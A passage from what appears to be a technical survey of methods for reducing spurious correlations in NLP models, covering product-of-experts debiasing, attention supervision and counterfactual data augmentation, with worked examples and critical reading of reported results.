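Product of experts, which trains a main model together with a deliberately biased one, needs no marked words. The loss applies to the product of the two models' predictions. If $p_b$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities from the biased and main models, the combined prediction is

$$p_e(y)=\frac{p_b(y)\,p_m(y)}{\sum_{y'}p_b(y')\,p_m(y')}.$$

Suppose the task is to choose between "entailment" and "not entailment" for MNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. If the biased model gives entailment a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.5, the combined probability is 0.9. The gradient on the main model's scores is proportional to the difference between the combined prediction and the correct answer, which is 0.1 if the pair is an entailment and 0.9 if it is not. A pair that breaks the overlap rule therefore produces a gradient nine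 times as large as one that follows it. In ordinary training, the two gradients would be the same size, because both differences would be 0.5.

The rule is right for 89.2% of these pairs. If the biased model gives entailment exactly that probability, the 2,158 pairs that follow the rule pull the main model toward it with a total strength of 2,158 × 0.108, or about 233, and the 261 exceptions pull it away with a strength of 261 × 0.892, also about 233. The two cancel, so training doesn't move an undecided main model toward the rule. But if the biased model is overconfident and gives entailment a probability of 0.95, the pulls are 108 and 248, and the main model starts to learn the reverse of the rule.

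The biased model can be a classifier that sees only a known clue, such as the hypothesis without its premise. If the clue is unknown, researchers can add a separate output layer to the bottom layers of the main network, which retain more surface features. This one-stage version trains both models at once. According to Wang and colleagues, however, the shared layers keep their biases, and the correction reaches attention only indirectly, through gradients from the final prediction.

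Their method, Residual Attention Debiasing (READ), therefore gives the two models separate query and key matrices in the layers they share. The value matrices remain common, so both sets of attention weights average the same information. READ combines the main model's attention $a_m$ with the biased model's attention $a_b$:

$$a_e=(1-\alpha)\,a_m+\alpha\,a_b,\qquad \alpha=0.1.$$

| Step | Attention used | What happens to the output |
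|---|---|---|
| Training the biased model | $a_b$ | $p_b$ has its own loss |
| Training the main model | $a_e$ | $p_m$ is multiplied by $p_b$, and the loss applies to $p_e$ |
| Classifying new text | $a_m$ | $p_m$ is the prediction |

While the main model trains, gradients do not flow into $a_b$ or $p_b$. Otherwise, training could change the biased model to suit the combination, and the biased model would no longer reflect what ordinary training picks up.

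The biased attention already supplies part of the mixture, so the main attention only has to learn the rest. Suppose that in the review "Dull Freeman film", the biased attention gives the three words weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the mixture that best fits the data is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With $\alpha=0.1$, the main attention must then be about 0.31, 0.59 and 0.10. The correction lowers the weight on "Freeman" by only about one percentage point, so much of READ's effect probably comes from multiplying the predictions.

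Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying the attention weights, but training failed. In a two-token text, if the mixture gave a full stop a weight of $10^{-6}$ and the biased attention gave it $10^{-8}$, the main attention would have to put 99% of its weight on the full stop under multiplication.

READ's gains on the out-of-distribution tests involve a considerable trade-off. The scores are averages over five runs with BERT, except for the baseline, which Wang and colleagues took from earlier work.

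| Data | Ordinary BERT | READ, main prediction | READ, combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.8% | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| HANS | 60.2% | 73.1% | 64.8% |
| FEVER | 87.0% | 79.2% | 84.3% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 57.7% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| QQP (F1) | 88.4 | 84.5 | 87.7 |
| PAWS (F1) | 44.0 | 46.7 | 44.8 |

The main prediction gains 12.9 points on HANS and loses 5.2 on MNLI. It gains 11.0 points on FEVER-Symmetric and loses 7.8 on FEVER. On question pairs, it loses more on QQP (3.9 points) than it gains on PAWS (2.7, with a standard deviation of 1.7 between runs). Wang and colleagues suggest using the combined prediction $p_e$ when accuracy on familiar data matters more, but it did worse than ordinary BERT on both fact-checking tests.

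The version of each model was chosen by its accuracy on data like the training set, so the gains do not come from tuning on the out-of-distribution tests. The attention step's contribution is less clear. An earlier one-stage method without it scored 71.2% on HANS and 83.2% on MNLI. READ scored 1.9 points higher on HANS but 3.6 points lower on MNLI. On FEVER-Symmetric, READ led by 4.9 points. However, the earlier method also reweighted examples and added noise to the representations, so none of these comparisons isolates the attention step.

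READ is not derived from a causal graph, although Wang and colleagues describe spurious features as "non-causal". It assumes that whatever the biased model learns easily is spurious, without testing whether a feature affects the correct label. READ still helped on HANS and PAWS when the biased model had all twelve layers, which made it as large as the main model. A biased model of that size is close to an ordinarily trained classifier, so it also learns genuine evidence, such as the word "superb", and product of experts discourages the main model from learning that evidence too. This probably explains part of the drop in performance on MNLI, FEVER and QQP.

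### Marking which earlier words each word depends on

In a generative model, every position has its own row of attention weights, so supervision can specify which earlier words matter for which later ones. Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CAT*, short for Causal Attention Tuning, do this in four steps:

1. People write a few examples. In a sum about how many eagles there are, the total depends on the counts of the three species.
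2. A language model, ChatGLM-4-air, uses these examples to list similar dependencies for every training text.
3. A program turns each list into a matrix with a 1 where one token depends on another and a 0 elsewhere. It shifts the matrix up by one row, because the attention at each position helps to produce the next token.
4. The program averages the model's attention over all heads in all layers and compares the average with the matrix.

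For row $i$, let $C_i$ be the mean attention on the marked tokens and $N_i$ the mean on the other tokens up to that position. The extra loss, summed over the rows with marks, is

$$L_{\text{att}}=\sum_i\max\left(0,\;\alpha-\frac{C_i}{N_i}\right).$$

A row has no loss once its ratio reaches $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in READ). The weight of this loss shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each pass through the training data.

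To test the method, Han and colleagues built the Spurious Token Game, in which a model reads eight numbers about a person and predicts whether the risk of cancer is high or low. In the easier version, the risk is high if

$$1.2\times\text{smoking}+0.7\times\text{weight}-\text{exercise}\ge 7.2.$$

In the training data, three other numbers depend on these causes: yellow fingers is 1.5 times smoking, clothing size equals weight, and hormones is half of exercise, all rounded down. Room size and a certain gene are irrelevant. The out-of-distribution test draws all eight numbers independently, so clothing size no longer predicts weight.

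Here is one invented row, for the position that produces the answer. The marker at the start of the text has an average attention weight of 0.68, and each of the eight attributes has 0.04. The marked tokens are smoking, weight and exercise, so

$$C=0.04,\qquad N=\frac{0.68+5\times0.04}{6}=0.147,\qquad \frac{C}{N}=0.27.$$

With $\alpha=0.3$, the loss is 0.03. Raising the three marked weights from 0.040 to 0.0435 removes it.

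This loss is much weaker than its purpose suggests. Han and colleagues mostly used values of $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.35, so a causal word needs at most about a third of the attention that the other tokens receive on average. Values this low may make sense because the start marker receives so much attention. But the model can satisfy the loss by shifting attention to causal words from that marker alone, and clothing size may still receive more attention than weight.

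The table shows accuracy on the out-of-distribution tests, first after ordinary training and then after training with the attention loss. "Full" means training changed all the model's parameters, and "LoRA" means it changed only small added matrices. Scores are lower on the harder version of the game because it has more variables and the answer is a number from 0 to 100.

| Model | 400 examples | 800 examples | 1,600 examples | Harder game, 3,000 examples |
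|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, full | 53.5 → 63.8 | 60.8 → 66.3 | 65.3 → 77.0 | 4.1 → 6.1 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, LoRA | 59.3 → 65.5 | 56.8 → 63.5 | 61.5 → 69.5 | 5.9 → 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, full | 53.5 → 62.5 | 79.0 → 79.0 | 79.8 → 83.3 | 25.4 → 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, LoRA | 78.5 → 78.5 | 82.0 → 88.0 | 82.0 → 84.3 | 38.7 → 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 86.3 → 89.0 | 64.5 → 90.5 | 88.3 → 89.3 | 49.6 → 58.5 |

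Han and colleagues highlight Llama-3.1-8B's improvement from 64.5% to 90.5%. The same model improved by only 2.8 points with half as many training examples and by 1 point with twice as many. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 64.5% when the training set doubled, then recovered to 88.3% when it doubled again. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to spurious correlations, but every experiment used the same random seed, so it could also be one unlucky run. The median gain across the table, about 6 points, is probably a better guide than the 26-point gain they highlight.

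Even that result may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers searched for the best $\alpha$ for the easier game in steps of 0.05 but list only a training set and two test sets, with no separate data for choosing $\alpha$. On ordinary arithmetic and reasoning tasks, where they did use validation data, the average gain was 1.56 points.

The causal knowledge in this method comes entirely from the marks. In every training example of the easier game, clothing size equals weight, so a model cannot learn from the data alone which one causes cancer. The attention loss supplies that information, which ordinary training lacks. The results therefore show that a model can use such a hint, not that the method discovers causes. A useful comparison would have been a model that received the same hint in its prompt, or one trained with clothing size deleted. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the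 language model making the marks can introduce biases absent from the data.

*Learning to Focus* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls its method causal attention distillation, but the loss compares only the outputs of a small model and a large one, not their attention weights. The method takes problems that only the large model solves and uses gradients to find tokens that affect the small model's loss much more than the large one's. Such a token counts as "confounding" if deleting it also lets both models answer correctly. The small model then learns to match the large one on the original problems and on versions without those tokens.

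This method intervenes on the text by deleting the token, which makes it more experimental than most attention supervision. However, it is not backdoor adjustment, which would average over the token's presence and absence. Compared with ordinary distillation, the method raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 33.0% to 34.4% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 50.3% to 51.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Deleting the same number of random tokens lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks, so the choice of tokens matters.

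### Does the model stop using what it stops attending to?

A model can meet an attention target without changing what it relies on. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, 1,024 in all. If one head puts 90% of its attention on clothing size, that adds less than 0.001 to the average over all heads. Training could meet the target by changing many heads that hardly affect the answer, without changing the influential one. This is a realistic worry because the actor's-name shortcut in GPT-2 depended heavily on a few heads near the top, and Zhou and colleagues traced failures on negated sentences to particular attention modules.

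Averaging over layers also hides differences. *SWEET* (2026) inserted an irrelevant clause into mathematics problems and compared how much attention the clause received from positions where the model's reasoning used it and from control positions in the same text. In the early layers, the two amounts were about the same. In four of the five models, the ratio of the first to the second peaked at about five or six, between 60% and 80% of the way up the network. Averaged over all layers, the ratio was only 1.6 to 3.5.

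Even if we could fully control the attention weights, the model might not ignore a word. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models, including BERT, that put little attention on forbidden tokens but still relied on them. The pattern of supervised weights could also encode the label, as in the combinatorial shortcuts that Bai and colleagues described.

A hate-speech classifier illustrates how much attention weights can diverge from a model's behaviour. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) supervised one attention head in BERT with words that annotators had marked in offensive and hateful posts. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) has since re-implemented the method.

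| Measure | BERT | With one supervised head |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| Agreement between attention and human marks | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Loss of confidence when the most-attended words are removed | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Loss of confidence when only those words remain | 0.057 | −0.013 |
| Telling normal posts that mention a group from toxic posts that don't | 0.709 | 0.718 |

Agreement with the human marks quadrupled, but removing the most-attended words affected the model no more than before. The model could now predict confidently from the highlighted words alone, as expected if people had marked informative words, but this does not mean that it relies on them when it has the whole post. The last row comes closest to testing the identity-term shortcut, and it barely improved. The score for separating toxic posts about a group from normal posts that mention no group rose from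 0.757 to 0.835. But when both toxic and normal posts mentioned a group, the model became worse at separating them, and the score fell from 0.762 to 0.714.

Eilertsen and colleagues also found that supervising any head in layers 6 to 11 gave much the same results. They present this as robustness, but one would also expect it if the classifier made little use of the supervised head and the head served mainly to highlight words.

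The other methods partly address this problem. Choi and colleagues checked the effect of each marked word's attention during training, then tested the trained model by shuffling its attention weights. Their method had the fewest cases where shuffling left the prediction unchanged, so the weights mattered more. This is partly because the method concentrates attention on fewer words, and shuffling nearly equal weights changes little. Ren and Xiong added an extra layer because they could not tell which existing heads to supervise. The classifier's final representation is the weighted average from that layer, so those weights cannot be irrelevant, but the representations being averaged have already passed through all the unsupervised layers below.

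READ changes attention inside the network, and Wang and colleagues measured the effect on PAWS. Ordinary BERT gave each word that occurred in only one of the two questions 0.25 percentage points less attention than a shared word, while READ gave it 0.27 points more. The shift is in the right direction to weaken the overlap shortcut, but they did not test whether it caused the improvement in F1.

Han and colleagues say they average over all heads because each head's importance is difficult to measure. They show that attention to the causal words grew as they raised $\alpha$, and that accuracy improved up to a point. Accuracy on the out-of-distribution test is stronger evidence that the model relied less on clothing size, since a model that still relied on it would do badly there whatever its attention looked like. But the attention loss also changes other parameters during training, so better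 accuracy does not prove that the corrected attention was responsible.

To establish that, researchers could intervene on the corrected heads after training, for example by restoring their old attention weights and checking whether the shortcut returns. Suppressing attention to an unwanted word is a riskier test because the word may also carry information the model needs. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attention to corrupted words in its input, and accuracy fell instead of recovering.

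## Training on counterfactual texts

If an actor's name occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews, the name alone doesn't help a classifier predict the label, so training doesn't encourage its use as a shortcut. Counterfactual augmentation creates this balance by adding texts to the training set, so the model and its attention layers don't need to be redesigned. Someone edits a copy of a training text just enough to make the opposite label correct, then adds the copy to the set with its new label.

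*Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives an example from reviews of Kindle books. "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" is negative, and replacing "boring" with "interesting" makes it positive. "Free" only describes the price, but it predicted "negative" in the paper's data because it was common in bad reviews.

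| Word | Original text: negative / positive | Original and edit: negative / positive |
|---|---|---|
| free | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| boring | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| interesting | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Across the original review and its edited version, "free" occurs once with each label, as does every other word the editor left unchanged. The editor needed to know only what made the review negative, and didn't have to suspect "free" in advance.

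The same thing happens in the thousand-review example, where "Freeman" occurred in 80 positive reviews and no negative ones, and "superb" in 60 positive and 10 negative. Suppose an editor reverses the sentiment of all 1,000 reviews without changing their length, replacing "superb" in the positive ones but keeping it in the negative ones. Across the original and edited reviews, "Freeman" occurs in 80 of each kind. Its signed frequency falls from 0.008 to zero, so the first training step would no longer move the name towards either label. "Superb" occurs in 70 positive and 10 negative reviews, so its signed frequency remains positive, at 0.003.

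### Reviews that people rewrote

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to do this editing. They excluded the longest fifth of IMDB reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half of them positive. They asked two workers to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. The researchers inspected every edit, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review, which gave them 1,707 pairs for training. Workers spent about five minutes on each edit and earned $0.65 for it. The study cost $10,778, including a second dataset for natural language inference.

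Besides swapping adjectives, some workers put "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes to suggest sarcasm, or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". They also changed ratings, for example from 3 out of 10 to 8 out of 10. Ratings therefore kept their association with the label, although Bansal and Sharma had treated them as a spurious feature of IMDB reviews. The correlations that the method removes depend on what the editors consider part of sentiment. Two editors of the same review seldom changed the same words. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that either of them changed, and 16.2% in the longest reviews.

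Each cell below shows accuracy on original test reviews, then on edited ones. The SVM (a linear classifier) and Naive Bayes use only word counts.

| Training reviews | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 74.9 / 47.3 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 / 91.2 | 50.9 / 88.7 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 1,700 original + 1,700 edited | 83.7 / 87.3 | 86.1 / 91.2 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
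| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 82.4 / 48.2 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 84.3 / 42.8 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original + 1,700 edited | 87.8 / 76.2 | 85.2 / 48.4 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The third and fourth rows are the fair comparison because they use equal amounts of text. With edits in the training data, BERT gained 9.0 points on edited reviews and lost 1.7 on original ones, while the SVM gained 33 points and lost 1.4. In the last row, the 1,700 edits barely change the word counts in 19,000 reviews, and Naive Bayes still did worse than guessing on edited reviews. BERT needed far fewer edits, perhaps because it had already learned what the edited words mean in pretraining.

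The edited test reviews favour the augmented models because the same workers, following the same instructions, also wrote the edited training reviews. The edits also have a recognisable style, and BERT distinguished them from original reviews with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Text from other sources provides better evidence. With the same amount of training text, the edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. They raised the Bi-LSTM's accuracy on Amazon reviews from 65.9% to 82.7%. Five kinds of model were tested on the three sources, and the edits lowered accuracy in only one of the 15 comparisons, by less than a percentage point. Words such as "horror" and "romantic", which had been among the linear models' strongest predictors, no longer predicted sentiment.

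For natural language inference (NLI), workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis of an SNLI pair, once for each of the two other labels. When they rewrote only the premise, the same hypothesis appeared in three pairs with three different labels, so the hypothesis alone could not determine the label. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, but 44.0% after training on a set of the same size that included edited pairs. BERT's accuracy on pairs with an edited premise rose from 44.6% to 64.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 77.8% to 73.5%.

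### Finding the words automatically

Paying people to edit every text is slow, so Wang and Culotta looked for a way to predict which words are genuine evidence. For each strongly predictive word, their method removes the word from a sentence and searches the dataset for the most similar context around a different word. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive review, and its closest match, with "rare" in place of "refreshing", comes from a negative one. A phrase about the direction of Spielberg matches one about the direction of someone called Kevin, and both are positive. If labels are +1 and −1, the estimated effect of word $w$ over the $N$ sentences $s$ that contain it is

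$$\tau_w=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,\ni\, w}\left(y_s-y_{s^*}\right),$$

where $s^*$ is the match for $s$. The first pair contributes 2 to the sum and the second contributes 0, which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label and "Spielberg" does not.

Good matches are often missing, so a second classifier receives this estimate along with measures of how close the matches were. After training on 113 to 264 hand-labelled words per dataset, it ranked a random genuine word above a random spurious one 66% to 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on words from a different dataset for the same task did so 70% to 74% of the time, so each new dataset may not need its own labelled words.

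Wang and Culotta then deleted the words that this classifier rated most likely to be spurious. On sentences where a spurious word pointed to the wrong label, the sentiment classifier's ranking score (where 50 is again guessing and 100 is perfect) improved by up to 20 points for IMDB and 30 for Kindle. The score fell by about 20 points on sentences where the word pointed to the right label. Those sentences were more common in IMDB, so overall performance there declined.

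Wang and Culotta's method generates edits by changing the causal words in a text and keeping the spurious ones. It treats a word as causal if a nearly identical context occurs with a different word in its place and the opposite label. On IMDB, it selected 32 words, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them were causal. A program then replaces each causal word in a text with an antonym from a dictionary and reverses the label. The table shows the accuracy of a logistic regression classifier on the original test texts, then on texts that people had edited.

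| Added to the original training texts | IMDB | Kindle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6 / 61.5 | 88.8 / 51.4 |
| Automatic edits, words found by the method | 74.2 / 74.4 | 86.6 / 62.4 |
| Automatic edits, all causal words listed by people | 77.3 / 85.7 | 75.2 / 72.0 |
| Edits by people | 81.8 / 86.9 | – |

On IMDB, the fully automatic version gained 12.9 points on edited reviews but lost 7.4 on original ones. When people supplied a list of 282 causal words, the program came within about a point of human editors on the edited reviews. Knowing which words to change therefore matters more on those reviews than writing fluent edits. Unlike the program, human editors also avoided the loss on original reviews.

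The shortcut also weakened less than expected from the counts for a single pair. The coefficient of "free" in the Kindle data moved only from −1.41 to −0.92, because the program can only edit texts in which it recognises a causal word, and "free" keeps its old association in the rest.

### Comparing a text with its altered copies

Contrastive methods compare an edited copy with its original, so the copy doesn't have to be a separate labelled example. They train the model to give the two texts similar representations if they differ in something irrelevant, and dissimilar ones if they differ in something causal.

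In 2022, Choi, Jeong and colleagues, in *C2L*, combined this with a new test for causal words. Two of the researchers had earlier developed the counterfactual test for attention marks, which relies on a single change to the prediction. One bad prediction can spoil such a test, so C2L uses four:

1. Rank the words by how strongly the classifier's loss responds to them.
2. Ask a pretrained BERT for four substitutes for the top word.
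3. Classify the four new versions of the text. If the predictions divide evenly between the labels, count the word as causal. Otherwise, try the next word.
4. Make one copy of the text with the causal word masked ($x^-$) and another with some other word masked ($x^+$).

The loss added to the usual one is

$$\max\big(0,\;1+d(x,x^+)-d(x,x^-)\big),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two representations. If the copy without the irrelevant word is at distance 0.4 and the copy without the causal word is at 0.9, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the second copy is at least 1 further away than the first.

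Voting over four predictions reduces the effect of random mistakes, but all four come from the same classifier. If that classifier has learned to associate some actors with good films and others with bad ones, substituting two actors of each kind would make an actor's name look causal.

C2L raised BERT's accuracy on the human-edited reviews from 89.3% to 92.6% when the training data was the 1,700 original IMDB reviews. The best version with a single substitution reached 92.0%, so the vote contributed little. On edited NLI pairs, the gain was 1.8 points, with a standard deviation of about 2 between runs. The 89.3% baseline is also puzzling, because Kaushik and colleagues had reported 82.2% for BERT with the same training and test reviews. Differences in how the two groups trained BERT apparently mattered more than C2L did. C2L's results are more convincing when the training and test reviews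 come from different datasets. It beat BERT in all six such combinations, by 0.7 to 3.1 points.

### When several words point the same way

Methods that identify causal words by their estimated effects can miss a word when others in the sentence express the same sentiment. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", replacing "excellent" leaves a positive review, so the word seems to have no effect. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, measured how much this matters in the Kindle reviews. They grouped sentences by the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, excluding the word whose effect they were estimating.

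| Surplus of words with the same sentiment | Average effect of a positive word | Average effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

A method that calls a word spurious when its effect is below some threshold would therefore tend to reject genuine words from emphatic reviews.

Cheng and colleagues propose ranking words by the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead. We can compute these from observed data under two assumptions: nothing outside the rest of the sentence influences both the word's presence and the label, and the word never pushes the label in the opposite direction from its usual one. Let $p_1$ be the probability of a positive label with a positive word in place, and $p_0$ the probability without it. The formulas in the paper then simplify to

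$$\mathrm{PN}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1},\qquad \mathrm{PS}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) both have the ordinary effect, $p_1-p_0$, as the numerator. Suppose adding "excellent" raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.90 in a neutral sentence, but only from 0.90 to 0.98 in one that already says "marvelous". The effect falls from 0.50 to 0.08 and PN from 0.56 to 0.08, but PS falls only from 0.83 to 0.80. So only sufficiency corrects the problem in this example, although the method worked best when it weighted the two equally.

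The second assumption fails when a sentence contains a negation, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, since "excellent" makes a sentence with "not" less positive. The method also fixes in advance what share of the candidate words count as causal. The best setting was 20%, so the method treats the other 80% as spurious whatever their scores. Training then compares each text with a copy that lacks the spurious words and one that lacks the causal words. The printed loss has the wrong sign, presumably because of a misprint, since minimising it would draw the text towards the copy without causal words.

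When they trained BERT on one review dataset and tested it on another, accuracy was 1.4 to 3.1 points higher than with ordinary training. But the gain over the best method based on ordinary effects was always below one point, so replacing those effects with PN and PS made little difference to accuracy. The shrinking effects in the Kindle data are still a useful warning.

Divergence Based Regularization, another method from 2025, masks tokens that are likely shortcuts and penalises the model if its predicted probabilities for the masked text differ from those for the original. It doesn't need to find the causal words. Unlike masking at prediction time, as in CORSAIR, this penalty changes what the network learns. The penalty is appropriate when the masked token is an actor's name, but it would be a mistake when the token is a necessary word, such as "not" in an NLI hypothesis.

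### Replacing the events in a reasoning problem

Generative language models can acquire spurious associations in pretraining, before anyone has a labelled dataset to edit. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, address this for formal reasoning, where the answer depends on the structure of a problem and not on what it is about. In their causal graph, the events in a problem ($E$) and its logical structure ($S$) both shape the wording ($X$), but only the structure determines the answer ($Y$):

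$$E\rightarrow X\leftarrow S\rightarrow Y.$$

Real text contains some combinations of events and structures far more often than others, so a model can learn to guess the answer from the events. Causality-Aware Post-Training (CAPT) removes the events in five steps:

1. People annotate two or three example problems.
2. GPT-4o-mini uses them to find the events in every training problem and replace them with numbered placeholders. "Husbands set the alarm" becomes "symbol 1 = 1", and its negation becomes "symbol 1 = 0".
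3. A program checks that each problem uses its placeholders consistently, and repeats the previous step if not.
4. The program assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder, so that no letter can become a new clue.
5. The model trains on the rewritten problems, with both the reasoning and the final answer as targets.

New problems go through the same rewriting before the model sees them. Averaging over the random letters leaves

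$$P(Y\mid X)=\sum_s P(Y\mid s)\,P(s\mid X),$$

in which the events no longer appear. The human edits of film reviews change the evidence and reverse the label. CAPT does the opposite, changing what is irrelevant and keeping the label.

Gui and Ji tested CAPT on CLadder, a set of formal questions about cause and effect, and PrOntoQA, a set of logical deductions. With only 100 training examples, models of about 3 billion parameters did better than both ordinary fine-tuning and larger language models, on familiar and out-of-distribution problems. But before the small model starts, an unfamiliar problem must be rewritten to look like a training problem, which depends on a second language model that can find events without bias. The rewriting also needs a task where the names of things never matter. In a film review, CAPT could safely replace an actor's name with a letter, but most of the other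 words are evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

### The same amount of ordinary data

For NLI, the case for human edits weakened within about a year. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 original and edited pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on just the 1,700 originals from which the edits came. It then tested each model on MNLI, which has the same task but more varied text.

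Adding edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the 8,300 ordinary pairs worked just as well, so the benefit could have come from having more data. Edits also add little variety, because each one repeats most of another text. The augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, while the ordinary set of the same size contained 60,200. Huang and colleagues note that if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

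One test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the correct label. On this test, the model augmented with the edits did worse than the model trained on ordinary pairs, and worse even than the one trained on only the 1,700 originals.

These results are compatible with the 20-point gain on edited premises, because that test used the same kind of edits as the training data. They are harder to reconcile with the film review results, where models trained on augmented data also did better on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp. The difference may arise because people use much the same words to judge films, products and restaurants, while NLI involves numbers, negation, word meaning and grammar, and an edit usually changes only one of these.

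### What narrow edits leave out

Joshi and He (2021) extended this idea to edits in general in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. For example, a premise might describe a lady standing beside her two children while they eat a pizza, with the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker can turn the entailment into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking" in the hypothesis. "Two" then occurs once with each label, just as "free" did in the book review. But "two" is genuine evidence here, because changing it to "three" would also have produced a contradiction. Counting how often each word occurs with each label therefore makes any genuine evidence that the editor left unchanged look spurious.

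They proved a version of this for a linear model with unlimited data. Each text has robust features, whose relationship with the label is stable, and spurious ones, whose relationship with it can change. Both have opposite averages in positive and negative texts. An edit moves robust features to their average in the other class. If it moves all of them, the spurious features have no association with the label in the combined data, and the model gives them no weight. If it moves only some, the unedited robust features also lose their association with the label and get no weight.

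Let $a$ be the share of the robust features' total strength that the edits cover, measured by the squared length of their average. Assume that all features have unit variance and that the spurious features are as strong overall as the robust ones. On new data without the spurious correlation, the mean squared difference between the ordinary model's output and the ideal model's is 1/6, or 0.17. For the augmented model it is

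$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

This is 0.27 when $a=0.3$, so the edits make the model worse, and 0.06 when $a=0.8$, where they help a lot. The break-even point is $a=0.5$. Joshi and He put it at about 0.77, but one term in their proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited features. With the correction, augmentation helps over a wider range of $a$, though the argument still holds.

They sorted the SNLI edits by type. They then trained RoBERTa on 700 originals plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. Each column shows accuracy on one type of edit.

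| Training data | Word swap | Insertion | Phrase swap | Number | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase swaps | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on word swaps did better than ordinarily trained models on new word swaps, but worse on every other type of edit. Training on insertions lowered scores on negation by 14 points, although that test has only 80 examples. Training on phrase swaps, the broadest type, transferred best.

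The damage depends on the share of edits in the training data. When edits made up only 10% of 7,000 examples, most of the losses and most of the gains disappeared. The pattern was also weaker in BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage. Training on BoolQ with some word swaps improved accuracy on all the other types of edit, by almost 12 points for phrase swaps.

When Joshi and He included more types of edit in a training set of fixed size, accuracy on MNLI rose. Edits helped only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. In larger sets, ordinary SNLI data worked better, presumably because new examples kept adding variety while new edits mostly repeated the same few types. Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. On MNLI, edits raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

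Edits can strengthen the correlations they are supposed to break. Many workers seem to have turned entailments into contradictions by inserting "not", which is quick. Contradiction was already the most common label among original pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and including the edits raised its share. High word overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, the model trained on ordinary data had an accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 55.7% for the model trained with edits. Both models scored below 10% on the HANS non-entailments.

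### Broader edits and a different loss

Joshi and He do not dispute that editors choose useful words. They cite a 2021 follow-up by Kaushik and others, which found that adding noise to the edited words reduced accuracy more than adding noise elsewhere. But they object that the edited words are only part of the evidence, which suggests two remedies.

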